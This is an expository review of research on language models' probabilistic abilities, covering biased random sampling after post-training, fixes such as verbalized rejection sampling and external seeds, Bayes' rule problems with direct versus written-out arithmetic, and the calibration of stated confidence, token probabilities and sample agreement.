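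The results show that a count can lose information. When Jang and colleagues reversed the 70:30 odds, GPT-4o switched from choosing A in all 200 calls to choosing B in all 200. The count showed which outcome was more likely but not by how much, so no formula could recover the 70% from it. When the answer depends on which colour comes first, as with purple and white marbles, the count doesn't even show which outcome is more likely.

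### Base and post-trained models

Post-training makes these failures considerably worse. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for a random digit and read the token probabilities of the ten possible answers. One version was the base model, which had not been post-trained.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
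| Base model | 10% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Post-trained model | 1% | 0% | 1% | 69% | 4% | 8% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The base model's total variation distance from equal probabilities is 0.11, and the post-trained model's is 0.65.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) found the same change in many more models. Ansari calculated the exact probability of each whole number from 1 to $N$ by multiplying the probabilities of each token in the number and of stopping after it. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models that gave usable answers, the post-trained one was further from uniform on numbers from 1 to 30. The smallest increase in distance was from 0.15 to 0.26. The largest was in Google's Gemma 3 4B, from 0.14 to 0.97, the maximum possible with 30 options. After post-training, the model gave 17 a probability of more than 99.9%.

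The favourite number differed between models, and a model's favourite before post-training did not predict its favourite afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17 before post-training and 15 afterwards. Some patterns were widely shared. On numbers from 1 to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of 10 about 92% of their fair share, and the typical post-trained model gave them almost none. People asked for a random number might avoid round ones because they don't look random, and post-training may reinforce a similar tendency, but Ansari's measurements don't test that explanation.

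Different prompts could confound a comparison of base and post-trained models, because base models do not reliably follow instructions and so usually see a few worked examples first. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the network instead of the prompt. They took the difference between the weights, or internal parameters, of a base model and its post-trained version, and added a fraction of it to the base model. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average error was 0.20 for the base model, 0.46 with the full difference added, and 0.52 with 125% of it, which goes beyond the released model.

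They also measured OLMo 2 after each stage of its training. The error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferred answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Further pretraining on code did not make Qwen2.5 a worse sampler, so the problem seems to come from post-training rather than from additional training in general. Even so, all three base models in Jang and colleagues' main comparison did badly on both uneven five-way distributions.

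### Temperature and reasoning as repairs

Raising the temperature increases the chance of unlikely answers, but it did not make the models sample faithfully. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2, and the highest p-value for the bell curve was 7 × 10⁻⁸, far too small for a faithful sampler. At higher temperatures, up to 10, the models often failed to write their answer in the required format.

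Jang and colleagues' measurements of GPT-4o show why changing the temperature has so little effect. With the 70:30 prompt, the model's scores for A and B differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Reducing that difference to the correct value, $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Without the instruction about odds, the scores differed by only 6.5, so telling the model to favour A 70% of the time made it even less likely to answer B.

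Reasoning before the answer did not solve the problem either, though it added some variety to Qwen3's answers. When Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off and asked Qwen3 for a number from 1 to 100, it always answered 42. Xiao and colleagues asked models for explanations of up to 500 words before each flip. Longer explanations slightly improved Llama 3.1's results but did not consistently help GPT-4.1 nano or Qwen2.5.

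In one prompt, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to pick a random number between 0 and 1, and to answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The procedure is sound, but it failed because every number GPT-4o picked across 200 calls was between 0.23 and 0.65. GPT-4o followed the rule correctly each time, so it always answered A.

### Randomness from outside

The same procedure works when a program supplies the random number. Gu and colleagues put one in the prompt, such as 0.639, and asked Qwen3-32B to choose from seven colours. The model multiplied 0.639 by 7 to get 4.47, rounded down to 4, and took the fifth colour because it counted from zero. With a different random number in each call, versions of Qwen3 with 8 billion or more parameters passed the tests for both the digits and the bell curve. This is strong evidence that the models lack a source of randomness rather than an understanding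 of the distributions.

Letting a model run code can supply that randomness, but the result depends on the seed, the starting value for the random-number generator. In one test, Gemini models wrote correct sampling code, but the results were not random, probably because the software environment used the same seed every time. Gemini 3 Pro sampled correctly when prompted to use the current time as the seed. Asking the models to invent a seed brought the bias back, because they chose certain seeds more often than others.

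Xiao and colleagues proposed verbalized rejection sampling, in which a program flips a fair coin and the model decides which flips to keep. Suppose the target is a coin that gives a 1 with probability $p = 0.3$. The fair coin gives a 1 with probability $q = 0.5$.

1. The program flips the fair coin to get a candidate $x$, which is 0 or 1.
2. A prompt describes both coins, gives the candidate, and asks the model to accept or reject it.
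3. If the model accepts, the program keeps the candidate. Otherwise it flips again.

For the kept flips to match the target, the model should accept a candidate with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}, \qquad M = \max\left\{\frac{p}{q},\ \frac{1-p}{1-q}\right\}$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of $x$ under the target coin and the fair coin. Dividing by $M$ keeps both acceptance probabilities at or below 1. Here $M$ is 1.4, so the model should accept every 0, and should accept a 1 with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or 43%. Out of 100 candidates it would keep about 50 zeros and 21 ones, which makes 30% ones.

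The method cut Llama 3.1's summed error, averaged over four wordings, from 19.81 to 6.08. It also reduced the other three models' error, in most cases by more than half. This is surprising, because deciding whether to accept a 1 is itself a biased coin flip, which models do badly.

One reason it works is that half of the decisions are not random at all. A model only has to accept every 0, and the models in the experiment did this reliably. The fair coin also limits the damage from mistakes about the 1s. For a target of 50% or less, the share of ones among the kept flips is

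$$\frac{A(1)}{1 + A(1)}$$

If the model accepts 53% of the ones instead of 43%, the final share of ones is 35% instead of 30%, so a ten-point error shrinks to about five. Even a model that accepts every 1 ends up with 50% ones, while a model that samples directly and always gives the same answer could end up with 100%. The error shrinks less for rare outcomes. With a target of 10%, a ten-point error in the acceptance rate still shifts the result by about seven points.

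Xiao and colleagues checked whether the unusual prompt caused the improvement. They removed the outside randomness by always giving a 1 as the candidate, and adjusted the target to keep the correct acceptance probability in the same range. The error was 11.86, so the prompt alone seemed to help. However, Llama had often left $M$ out of the calculation in its explanations. When the prompt instructed Llama to include $M$, the error went back up to 18.45 without outside randomness but was still 7.36 with the full method, so most of the benefit comes from the procedure.

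*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that uses only prompts and arithmetic, with no external tool. It also describes an earlier method, String Seed of Thought, in which a model writes a random string and uses it to make a choice. A long string might work where a single invented seed fails, because the small amount of randomness in each character adds up.

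### Many draws in one reply

Models match a given distribution better when they produce all their draws in a single reply. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, asking either for 1,000 values in one reply or for one value in each of 1,000 separate calls. With a single reply, the best model passed a statistical test on six of the 15 distributions and the median model passed on one. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none. Even for a coin that gives a 1 with probability 70%, eight of the models missed the correct share of 1s by at least 27 percentage points with separate calls, while none missed it by more than 16 points in a single reply.

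Generating all the values in a single reply helps because each value can depend on the earlier ones. After writing several 7s, the model can write a different digit. A separate call doesn't include the earlier values, so the model gives its most common answer again. Gu and colleagues tested this by making separate calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro that included earlier draws. When the prompt listed all of them, the digits were fairly evenly distributed, though the model tended to avoid its recent choices. When the prompt gave only the last draw, the model mostly alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2.

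Values can appear in the right proportions without being random. Some of the long replies that Gu and colleagues collected repeated the same pattern every ten values. The first value was also biased across replies, as expected, since the model generates it with no earlier values in the list. Zhao and colleagues found that for two models, errors grew as lists went beyond 1,000 values.

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for shorter lists of coin flips. With one flip per list, the error was 0.45, about as bad as ordinary sampling. With two, it was zero, because every list had one head and one tail. Two flips of a real fair coin match half the time, so these pairs represented a fair coin's probabilities accurately but were poor random samples. Ten lists of 20 flips had nearly the same sequence of heads and tails.

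Asking a model for 20 answers in one reply is therefore closer to asking it to state a probability than to sampling it 20 times. A study that counts the answers in such a list may report a stated probability as a sampled frequency.

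## Direct answers and step-by-step calculation on problems with a known solution

In the experiments on random draws, a model could state the right probability by copying it from the prompt. Stating the right probability is harder in a Bayes' rule problem, because the prompt gives every input but the model has to work out the answer. Since the exact answer is known, researchers can measure how much error a direct answer contains and how much of it disappears when the model writes out the calculation.

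### A rare illness and a positive test

Suppose 1% of people have an illness. A test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it (the hit rate) and for 10% of those who don't (the false-alarm rate). A randomly chosen person tests positive. How likely is this person to be ill?

Out of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, 990 also test positive. Ill people therefore account for 90 of the 1,080 positive results, or 8.33%. Bayes' rule does the same sum with probabilities:

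$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.009}{0.108} = 8.33\%$$

Working with odds is often easier. The odds of illness start at 1 to 99. A positive result is nine times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one, so it multiplies the odds by nine, which makes them 1 to 11.

The best-known mistake on such problems is base-rate neglect, which means judging by the test result alone, as if illness and health were equally common. Here, both this mistake and copying the hit rate from the text give 90%, so an answer of 90% doesn't show which one the model made. A second test with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% separates them, because base-rate neglect gives about 94% and copying gives 80%.

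| Method | First test (90%, 10%) | Second test (80%, 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 8.3% | 13.9% |
| Ignoring the base rate | 90% | 94.1% |
| Giving the base rate half its proper weight | 47.5% | 61.7% |
| Copying the hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| Copying the false-alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| Copying the base rate | 1% | 1% |

Copying the false-alarm rate of the first test gives an answer that is, by luck, within two percentage points of the right one, so a single problem is weak evidence that a model has calculated anything. Varying the base rate and checking how the model's answers change gives better evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the answer equal the log-odds of the base rate plus a constant that depends on the test. If a model applies the rule, plotting its answers against the base rates, both in log-odds, gives a line with a slope of 1. The slope is 0 if the model ignores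 the base rate and 0.5 if it gives the base rate half weight.

### Recent models on clean tables

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used both of these tests with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% in 20 newly written scenarios. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort, and the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. When the prompt asked for one percentage, no model's average error exceeded 0.022 percentage points and every slope was between 1.000 and 1.002, so there was no base-rate neglect to correct. People tend to do better when such a problem gives counts of people instead of percentages, but the models did equally well with either.

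As in Potash's test, though, the models could have worked through a calculation before giving a direct answer, because the prompt fixed only the format of the last line. The result is good evidence that recent models can solve the problem, but not that they can do so without intermediate steps.

### Short replies to problems in prose

Jhang's later experiments put the numbers into short stories and required replies of a few lines at most, mostly from models with reasoning turned off. In a pilot, GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, had an average error of 10.94 points when it gave one number. Asking for five different estimates with weights raised the error to 19.32. The error was 7.34 when the model had to give one number before listing the five, and 6.37 when it gave five estimates and was told to focus on the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. Each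 of these averages comes from only four problems, so a change of 15 points in one answer would be enough to erase the gap between 10.94 and 7.34. With Qwen3-8B, asking for five estimates lowered the error, from 29.94 to 18.28.

In a larger experiment, each model answered eight stories with every combination of four prompts and five answer scales, which ran from 0 to 7, 13, 15, 23 or 100. Almost every average in the next table therefore comes from 40 answers. The last column is for a prompt that asked for a starting value, a shift due to the evidence, and a final estimate, each on its own line.

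| Average error, in points | One number | Five weighted estimates | One number, then five | Start, shift, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.09 | 13.17 | 9.88 | 15.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.70 | 21.07 | 19.33 | 25.36 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 24.05 | 24.80 | 25.68 | 16.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.25 | 23.34 | 25.66 | 27.49 |

Only one model in the table, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned before replying. It was almost perfect with every prompt, so the stories themselves did not prevent correct answers. No prompt was best for all four of the other models. The three-line prompt, which looks most like a calculation, helped Nemotron but gave the remaining three their worst results.

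One possible reason is that the three lines do not match the steps of Bayes' rule. In the illness example, the same positive result raises a 1% base rate by 7 points, a 10% base rate by 40 and a 30% base rate by 49. A model can't fill in the correct shift unless it already has the answer, so splitting the estimate this way doesn't make the problem easier.

Copying was common in the weaker models. When Qwen3-8B answered on the scale from 0 to 100, 14 of its 32 answers to the stories were close to a percentage in the text. It copied less and made smaller errors on the other scales, which suggested that an unfamiliar scale might make a model calculate. Jhang then ran a preregistered test with four models, fixing the analysis plan before collecting the data. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–13 cut the share of replies repeating one of the story's numbers from 31% to 1%, but the average error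 rose by 6.8 points. Once converted back to percentages, the answers were near the story's numbers about as often as before.

The pilot's other promising idea, committing to one number first, also showed no clear benefit in a preregistered test on the same four models. It changed the average error on Bayes problems by −0.17 points, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to +1.4. GPT-4o mini was not among those models, so its improvement in the pilot could be real, but the method isn't a general remedy.

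### Room to write out the arithmetic

Jhang's second preregistered suite gives the clearest comparison of direct answers with step-by-step calculation, because the same models solved the same problems both ways. Besides Bayes problems, it included problems that combine rates from two groups. For example, if 60% of patients get a treatment that works 35% of the time and 40% get one that works 55% of the time, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 55% = 43%. Each of these problems came in two versions, one giving success rates and the other failure rates.

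| Prompt | Average error on Bayes problems | Average error on two-group problems |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Written arithmetic, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking the model to work through the arithmetic removed 85% of the error on Bayes problems and all of it on the two-group problems. This may have helped by giving the model room to calculate. Qwen3-8B used about 11 tokens when it gave one number, too few for any working, and about 178 when it wrote out the arithmetic. Unlike the three-line prompt, the arithmetic prompt let the model choose the steps.

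Asking for five estimates also seems to help on the two-group problems, but most of the improvement comes from one model. Gemma 4 26B's error was 31.5 points lower with weighted estimates than with one number. Across the other three models, the same prompt raised the average error by 2.8 points.

### Why five estimates are not better than one

Averaging several guesses often helps people, especially guesses made at different times, because some of the errors cancel. Asking a model for five estimates in one reply is a poor substitute, since it writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context. In one of Jhang's examples, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one number, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five, with weights that made the average 1.925%. The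 average was close to the single answer because the five estimates were a range around one guess.

In the preregistered suite, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points on Bayes problems and 2.05 points on two-group problems. It also widened the gap between answers to the success and failure versions by 3.88 points. To test whether the weighted averaging was the cause, Jhang took the replies that included weights and averaged the same five numbers without the weights. That changed each of the three figures by less than 0.07 points. The extra error must therefore come from the five numbers, which were worse when the prompt also asked for weights.

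Weights can matter much more when a model has already calculated the answer. On a small set of clean tables that Jhang used for development, Claude Sonnet 5.5's weighted averages were off by 0.88 points, while plain averages of the same numbers were off by 5.89. The model probably gave most of the weight to the value it had calculated and filled the remaining lines with values it rated unlikely.

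A range of estimates also biases the average in one direction near the ends of the scale. If the right answer is 100%, any wrong estimate is too low, so the average is too low as well. Jhang tested this by telling models that an outcome had happened and then asking how likely it was. On average, gpt-oss-120b fell 7.2 points short of 100% when it gave one number and 17.9 points short when it gave five. This was the only one of 45 preregistered tests in the main experiment to show an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about. Sonnet 5.5 fell 25 points short with one number, perhaps because it took the question to be about how predictable the outcome had been, and 21 points short with five.

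When a problem has several possible outcomes, it can help to leave part of the arithmetic to a program. Jhang gave models three options, exactly one of which had to be true. When the models had to make their three probabilities add up to 100%, their average error was 8.67 points. When a program rescaled the probabilities instead, the error was 7.40. Asking about each option in a separate call and then rescaling gave 6.96, which was not reliably better than 7.40. Neither rescaling method clearly improved how often the models gave the highest probability to the right option.

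### Evidence with a known direction but no known size

Everyday evidence rarely comes with a hit rate. Someone who sees wet ground and open umbrellas will think it has rained, and will be less sure after hearing about a water-splashing festival nearby. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang tested 15 model configurations on cases like this, using up to 240 pairs of a situation and a statement about it. Each pair came with one extra fact that made the statement more likely and one that made it less likely. Jhang asked for the probability before and after the extra fact in separate calls.

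Responsiveness to evidence was the average movement in the labelled direction. If $p_0$ is the first estimate, $p_S$ the estimate after the strengthening fact and $p_W$ the one after the weakening fact, then

$$s = \frac{(p_S - p_0) + (p_0 - p_W)}{2} = \frac{p_S - p_W}{2}$$

The starting estimate cancels out. Every configuration's estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points when it gave a single number. Introducing the fact with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned clearly reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 configurations.

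Asking for five weighted estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. But the answers often responded less to the evidence too, with changes in $s$ from −13.7 to +0.5 points. Averaging accounts for some of this loss. In 14 configurations, the estimate with the largest weight responded more than the weighted average, which responded more than the plain average.

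These data can't show whether any model moved too much or too little, because people had labelled only the direction in which each fact should move the probability. If a model gives rain a 90% probability and is then told about the festival, a drop to 70% and a drop to 20% both count as correct. A model that had been overreacting would become more accurate by moving less, so the reduced responsiveness could have helped or hurt accuracy. Some of the extreme answers may also have been right. On the clean tables, where the right answer was known, five estimates lowered Sonnet 5.5's slope from 1.00 to 0.94, so the reduced response to the base rate was a small error.

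### Conjunctions

Another test of coherence uses conjunctions, which are claims that two things are both true. A conjunction cannot be more likely than either of its parts, so the birdwatcher cannot be more likely to be a truck driver in a birdwatching club than to be a truck driver. People often judge the conjunction more likely when the added detail fits the description, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

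Jhang tested this with 20 character sketches, each paired with an unlikely statement and a fitting detail. When asked about the statement alone and the statement with the detail in separate calls, Qwen3-8B rated the combination 13.0 points higher on average, and gpt-oss-120b rated it 9.6 points higher. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average difference was close to zero or slightly in the correct direction. When asked for all the probabilities in one call, all six configurations rated the combination lower on average, by 2.8 to 7.8 points. Asking for five estimates made no clear difference.

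An average in the correct direction can hide individual violations, so these figures are not an error rate. Jhang cites Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), who found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's. The error seems to have become much rarer in stronger models, but it still occurs.

Although gpt-oss-120b had solved the Bayes tables almost perfectly, its probabilities were inconsistent when it answered related questions in separate calls with no numbers to work with. Putting the questions in one call was enough to correct the average, either because the logical constraint was then apparent from the prompt or because the model could adjust each answer to the others. Jhang's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

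### Updating more than once

Scientific and medical evidence usually arrives in several pieces, and each answer becomes the starting point for the next update. Suppose the patient in the first example takes two more tests, whose errors are independent, and both are positive. The odds go from 1:11 to 9:11 and then to 81:11, so the probability goes from 8.3% to 45% and then 88%. A model that rounds the first answer to 10% will get 50% and 90% instead. Its error grows from about two points to five after the first additional test, when the probability is closest to 50%, and then shrinks to about two after the second.

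Filbry and colleagues built the ProteinWorld environment to test longer sequences of updates. A language model invents names for proteins, their attributes and the experiments that measure them, and the environment links them with random probability distributions, so the tested model can't rely on remembered facts. The tested model starts with a given set of probabilities, chooses an experiment, sees the result and updates the probabilities. A program applies Bayes' rule to the same results to calculate the exact probabilities at each step, and the model's answers are compared with these. The score penalises a model most heavily for ruling out a protein class that the evidence still allows.

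The models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but with reasoning, recent models calculated the exact probabilities and remained consistent over more than ten results. In a harder version, where the probability of each result has no simple formula, models that could run code closely approximated the answer. These results agree with Jhang's finding about written arithmetic and extend it to problems too long or complicated to solve in a few lines.

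### Inputs the model has to supply

Writing out the calculation reliably corrects the model's biases when the prompt gives every number and the problem's structure is clear. Most real questions meet neither condition, so the model has to supply some inputs itself, and any errors in them carry through to the answer.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a problem without numbers. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each was the doctor, before and after learning that one of them had performed surgery. They also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji used these figures to calculate the answer each model should have given to be consistent with its own estimates.

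The models' answers were close to that standard, but the standard was sensitive to one input. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. With that input, Bayes' rule gives a 100% probability that the person who performed surgery is the doctor, no matter how likely that was beforehand. Suppose instead that the woman has a 30% chance of being the doctor, and that 30% of doctors and 0.5% of nurses perform surgery. Learning that she performed surgery then makes it 96% likely that she is the doctor. The difference is small here, but an input of zero makes the base rate irrelevant, however careful the calculation is.

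The order of the questions also changed the result. When Claude first estimated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery, it gave a final probability of 100% in all 210 sessions. When it estimated those percentages last, its median answer was 95%. Asking for the percentages first made the final answer match the calculation, which included a questionable estimate of zero.

When an event is rare, the result of a stepwise calculation depends mainly on how common the event is and how often the evidence appears without it. In the illness problem, mistaking a base rate of 1% for 2% raises the answer from 8.3% to 15.5%, and mistaking a false-alarm rate of 10% for 5% raises it to 15.4%. Mistaking the hit rate of 90% for 80% lowers it only to 7.5%.

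## Confidence in answers to factual and reasoning questions

A model has to answer a trivia question from memory, because the question gives it no numbers to copy or combine. The probability of interest is that its answer is right. Nobody knows the true probability for a single question, but researchers can grade many answers to measure how well calibrated the model's confidence is. They have mostly compared three measures of confidence: stated confidence, the token probability of the answer, and agreement among repeated samples. Since 2023, studies have disagreed about which is best.

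### An early disagreement

Tian and colleagues tested five chatbots on three sets of questions: TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They concluded that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Because they estimated those probabilities from ten samples, they were really comparing stated confidence with a sampled frequency. The stated number had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of chatbot and question set. GPT-4's results were typical:

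| GPT-4's ECE | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

For the last row, Tian and colleagues prompted the model for four different answers with a probability for each, and kept the most likely one. This helped much more than estimating a single probability five times did in Jhang's experiments, perhaps because listing alternatives lowers the model's confidence in its first answer.

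Other researchers soon reached different conclusions. According to the review of earlier work in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence, and Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities worked better for less common questions.

### One answer, three token probabilities

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang) argues that such results conflict partly because a token probability depends on all the text before it. Researchers have to choose that text when they compare the probability with stated confidence, and they have made different choices in published studies.

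They tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, which made 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. One prompt asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang then held the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed. They fed the same answer back into the network in three contexts and read its token probability each time:

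- after the bare question, followed by "Answer:";
- after the question alone, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply;
- after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

For answers longer than one token, the probability used was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Only the context varied, so it must have caused any change in the comparison.

The study tracked the gap between the two measures, calculated as the ECE of stated confidence minus the ECE of the token probability. In the bare context, the gap averaged 0.304 in absolute value. Switching to the original prompt shifted it by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. In 8 of the 20 settings, the switch changed which measure had the lower ECE, and the difference was statistically clear in both contexts.

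Averaging over the settings hides this effect, because the token probability's mean ECE was nearly the same in the bare context (0.309) and with the original prompt (0.308). But the direction of the error changed. The average token probability was 0.149 in the bare context, below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings, and 0.732 with the original prompt, above the accuracy in all 20. Which context looks better calibrated therefore depends on how hard the questions are. For a model that gets 70% of its answers right, an average of 0.732 is much closer to the accuracy than 0.149, while for one that gets 30% right, 0.149 is closer.

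If the context only rescaled the scores, a fixed formula could undo the distortion, as it could for a lowered temperature. A change in ranking is more serious because no formula that preserves the order of the scores can reverse it. For example, a right answer might score 0.2 and a wrong one 0.1 in one context, but 0.7 and 0.8 in another.

Kim and Kang found that the context changed the ranking. The token probability's AUROC rose in every setting, from an average of 0.568, little better than chance, to 0.757. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 in both contexts, which was higher than the token probability's average in one and lower in the other.

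Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking for just a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to give the token probability a slight lead in AUROC. This is probably because a chatbot often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of a two-word answer partly measures how likely the model is to be brief.

The experiment did not include sampled answers, so it explains the conflict between Tian's and Xiong's results only by analogy. Sampled answers come from the same token probabilities, so agreement among them probably also depends on the prompt.

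### Multiple choice in seven languages

The conflict is smaller when the model only has to answer with a single letter. When Kim and Kang used a multiple-choice format, the context shifted the AUROC gap by 0.043 on average and never changed which measure was better.

Terranova and colleagues compared four measures of confidence in 23 versions of open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The measures were token probabilities, agreement among ten samples, stated percentages, and phrases such as "probably". To turn the phrases into probabilities, they had crowdworkers in each language mark the range that each phrase suggested to them. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by sampled agreement, phrases, and then stated percentages. Tian, by contrast, found that stated confidence was better calibrated than sampling.

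The order did not hold when the models had to answer in their own words. In a check with models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the ECE was 0.537 for token probabilities and 0.490 for phrases, both very poor. Even in multiple choice, the ECE of the answer letter's token probability rose from 0.11 with a plain prompt to 0.28 when the model also had to express its confidence in words. Kim and Kang found a similar effect, although here the answers may have changed too.

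Post-training may explain some of the disagreement with Tian and colleagues, who tested only post-trained chatbots. In Terranova's comparison, post-training improved the calibration of confidence stated in phrases or percentages. It also made token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers better at ranking answers, but worse calibrated.

Calibration was also significantly better for questions in English than in every other language tested except French, and differences between languages remained after Terranova and colleagues controlled for accuracy. People also interpret phrases that express confidence differently. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to phrases meant to express low confidence than speakers of the other languages did.

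### Stated confidence at the top of the scale

The typical error in stated confidence is saturation, in which a model gives almost every answer a number near the maximum. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 TriviaQA questions and told them to state their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of a model's numbers were 95 or higher, with a range of 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Two models never gave a number below 50.

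Saturation makes a model overconfident and also destroys information. If a model gives 95% confidence after nearly every answer and is right 65% of the time, a formula can change 95% to 65%, but it can't identify which answers are wrong. The AUROC of the seven models' stated confidence ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and this modest ability to rank answers came from the few answers given lower confidence. The models did have some information about difficulty. When Cacioli averaged all seven models' stated confidence on each question, the average correlated at 0.50 with how hard the question was.

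The wording of the prompt probably contributes to saturation. Three of Cacioli's models were also in Kim and Kang's experiment, where a prompt asking for a "best guess" and its probability gave an average AUROC of 0.702 across all models and question sets. Offering ten phrases instead of a number did not fix saturation in Cacioli's test. With that prompt, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, possibly because it asked them to rate "the answer above" without first asking for an answer.

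Even when stated confidence varies, it can depend more on how an answer is worded than on whether it is correct. Kim and Kang had models rate their confidence in ready-made answers. The models rated correct answers only 5.6 points higher than plausible wrong answers to the same questions, and they gave both answers the same rating in 46% of pairs. On TriviaQA, replacing one correct form of an answer with the standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points, about twice the gap between correct and wrong answers.

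### Samples that agree on a wrong answer

A model that doesn't know the answer often gives the same wrong one each time, so agreement among its samples is not a reliable sign that the answer is correct. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined cases in which at least 80% of a model's samples agreed. The majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 50% of the time for the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. Treating the level of agreement as the probability of being correct would therefore overstate both models' accuracy in these cases by at least 28 percentage points. Agreement did correlate positively with correctness in all 12 combinations of model and test, but no correlation exceeded 0.6.

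Taking more samples doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer on 30% of calls and one particular wrong answer on 45%, the most common answer among 64 calls is right only about 8% of the time. Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with majority votes over 64 samples on difficult science questions. For the small models tested, voting lowered accuracy on most of the questions.

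How well agreement predicts correctness can also depend on how a model was trained. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compared models trained by different methods on problems unlike those they were trained on. With one training method, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 60% to 89% as agreement increased from just above 60% towards the maximum. With another, it fell from 53% to 43%.

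Stated confidence and sampled agreement can thus both be much too high. But if they are too high on different questions, combining them should work better than using either alone.

### Dividing confidence among rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, combined the two in a method called DiNCo. They suspected that models are suggestible, meaning that they assign a higher probability to a claim about an unfamiliar subject simply because it appears in the prompt. A model that has no information about someone called Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

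DiNCo uses such contradictions to correct the model's confidence:

1. The model answers the question and produces several rival answers.
2. Separate calls get its confidence in each answer. In a single call, the model could make the numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, which would hide the contradiction.
3. A program divides the confidence in the main answer, $f(c_0)$, by the total for all the answers, unless that total is below 1:

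$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\ \sum_{c} f(c)\right)}$$

4. The program averages the result with the share of sampled answers that match the main one.

Suppose the model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985. The total is 150%, so its confidence in 1980 falls to 60/150, or 40%. If three out of five samples say 1980, the final figure is the average of 40% and 60%, which is 50%. For a better-known person, the model might give 90% to the right year and 5% to each of two others. The total is 100%, so the 90% stays the same.

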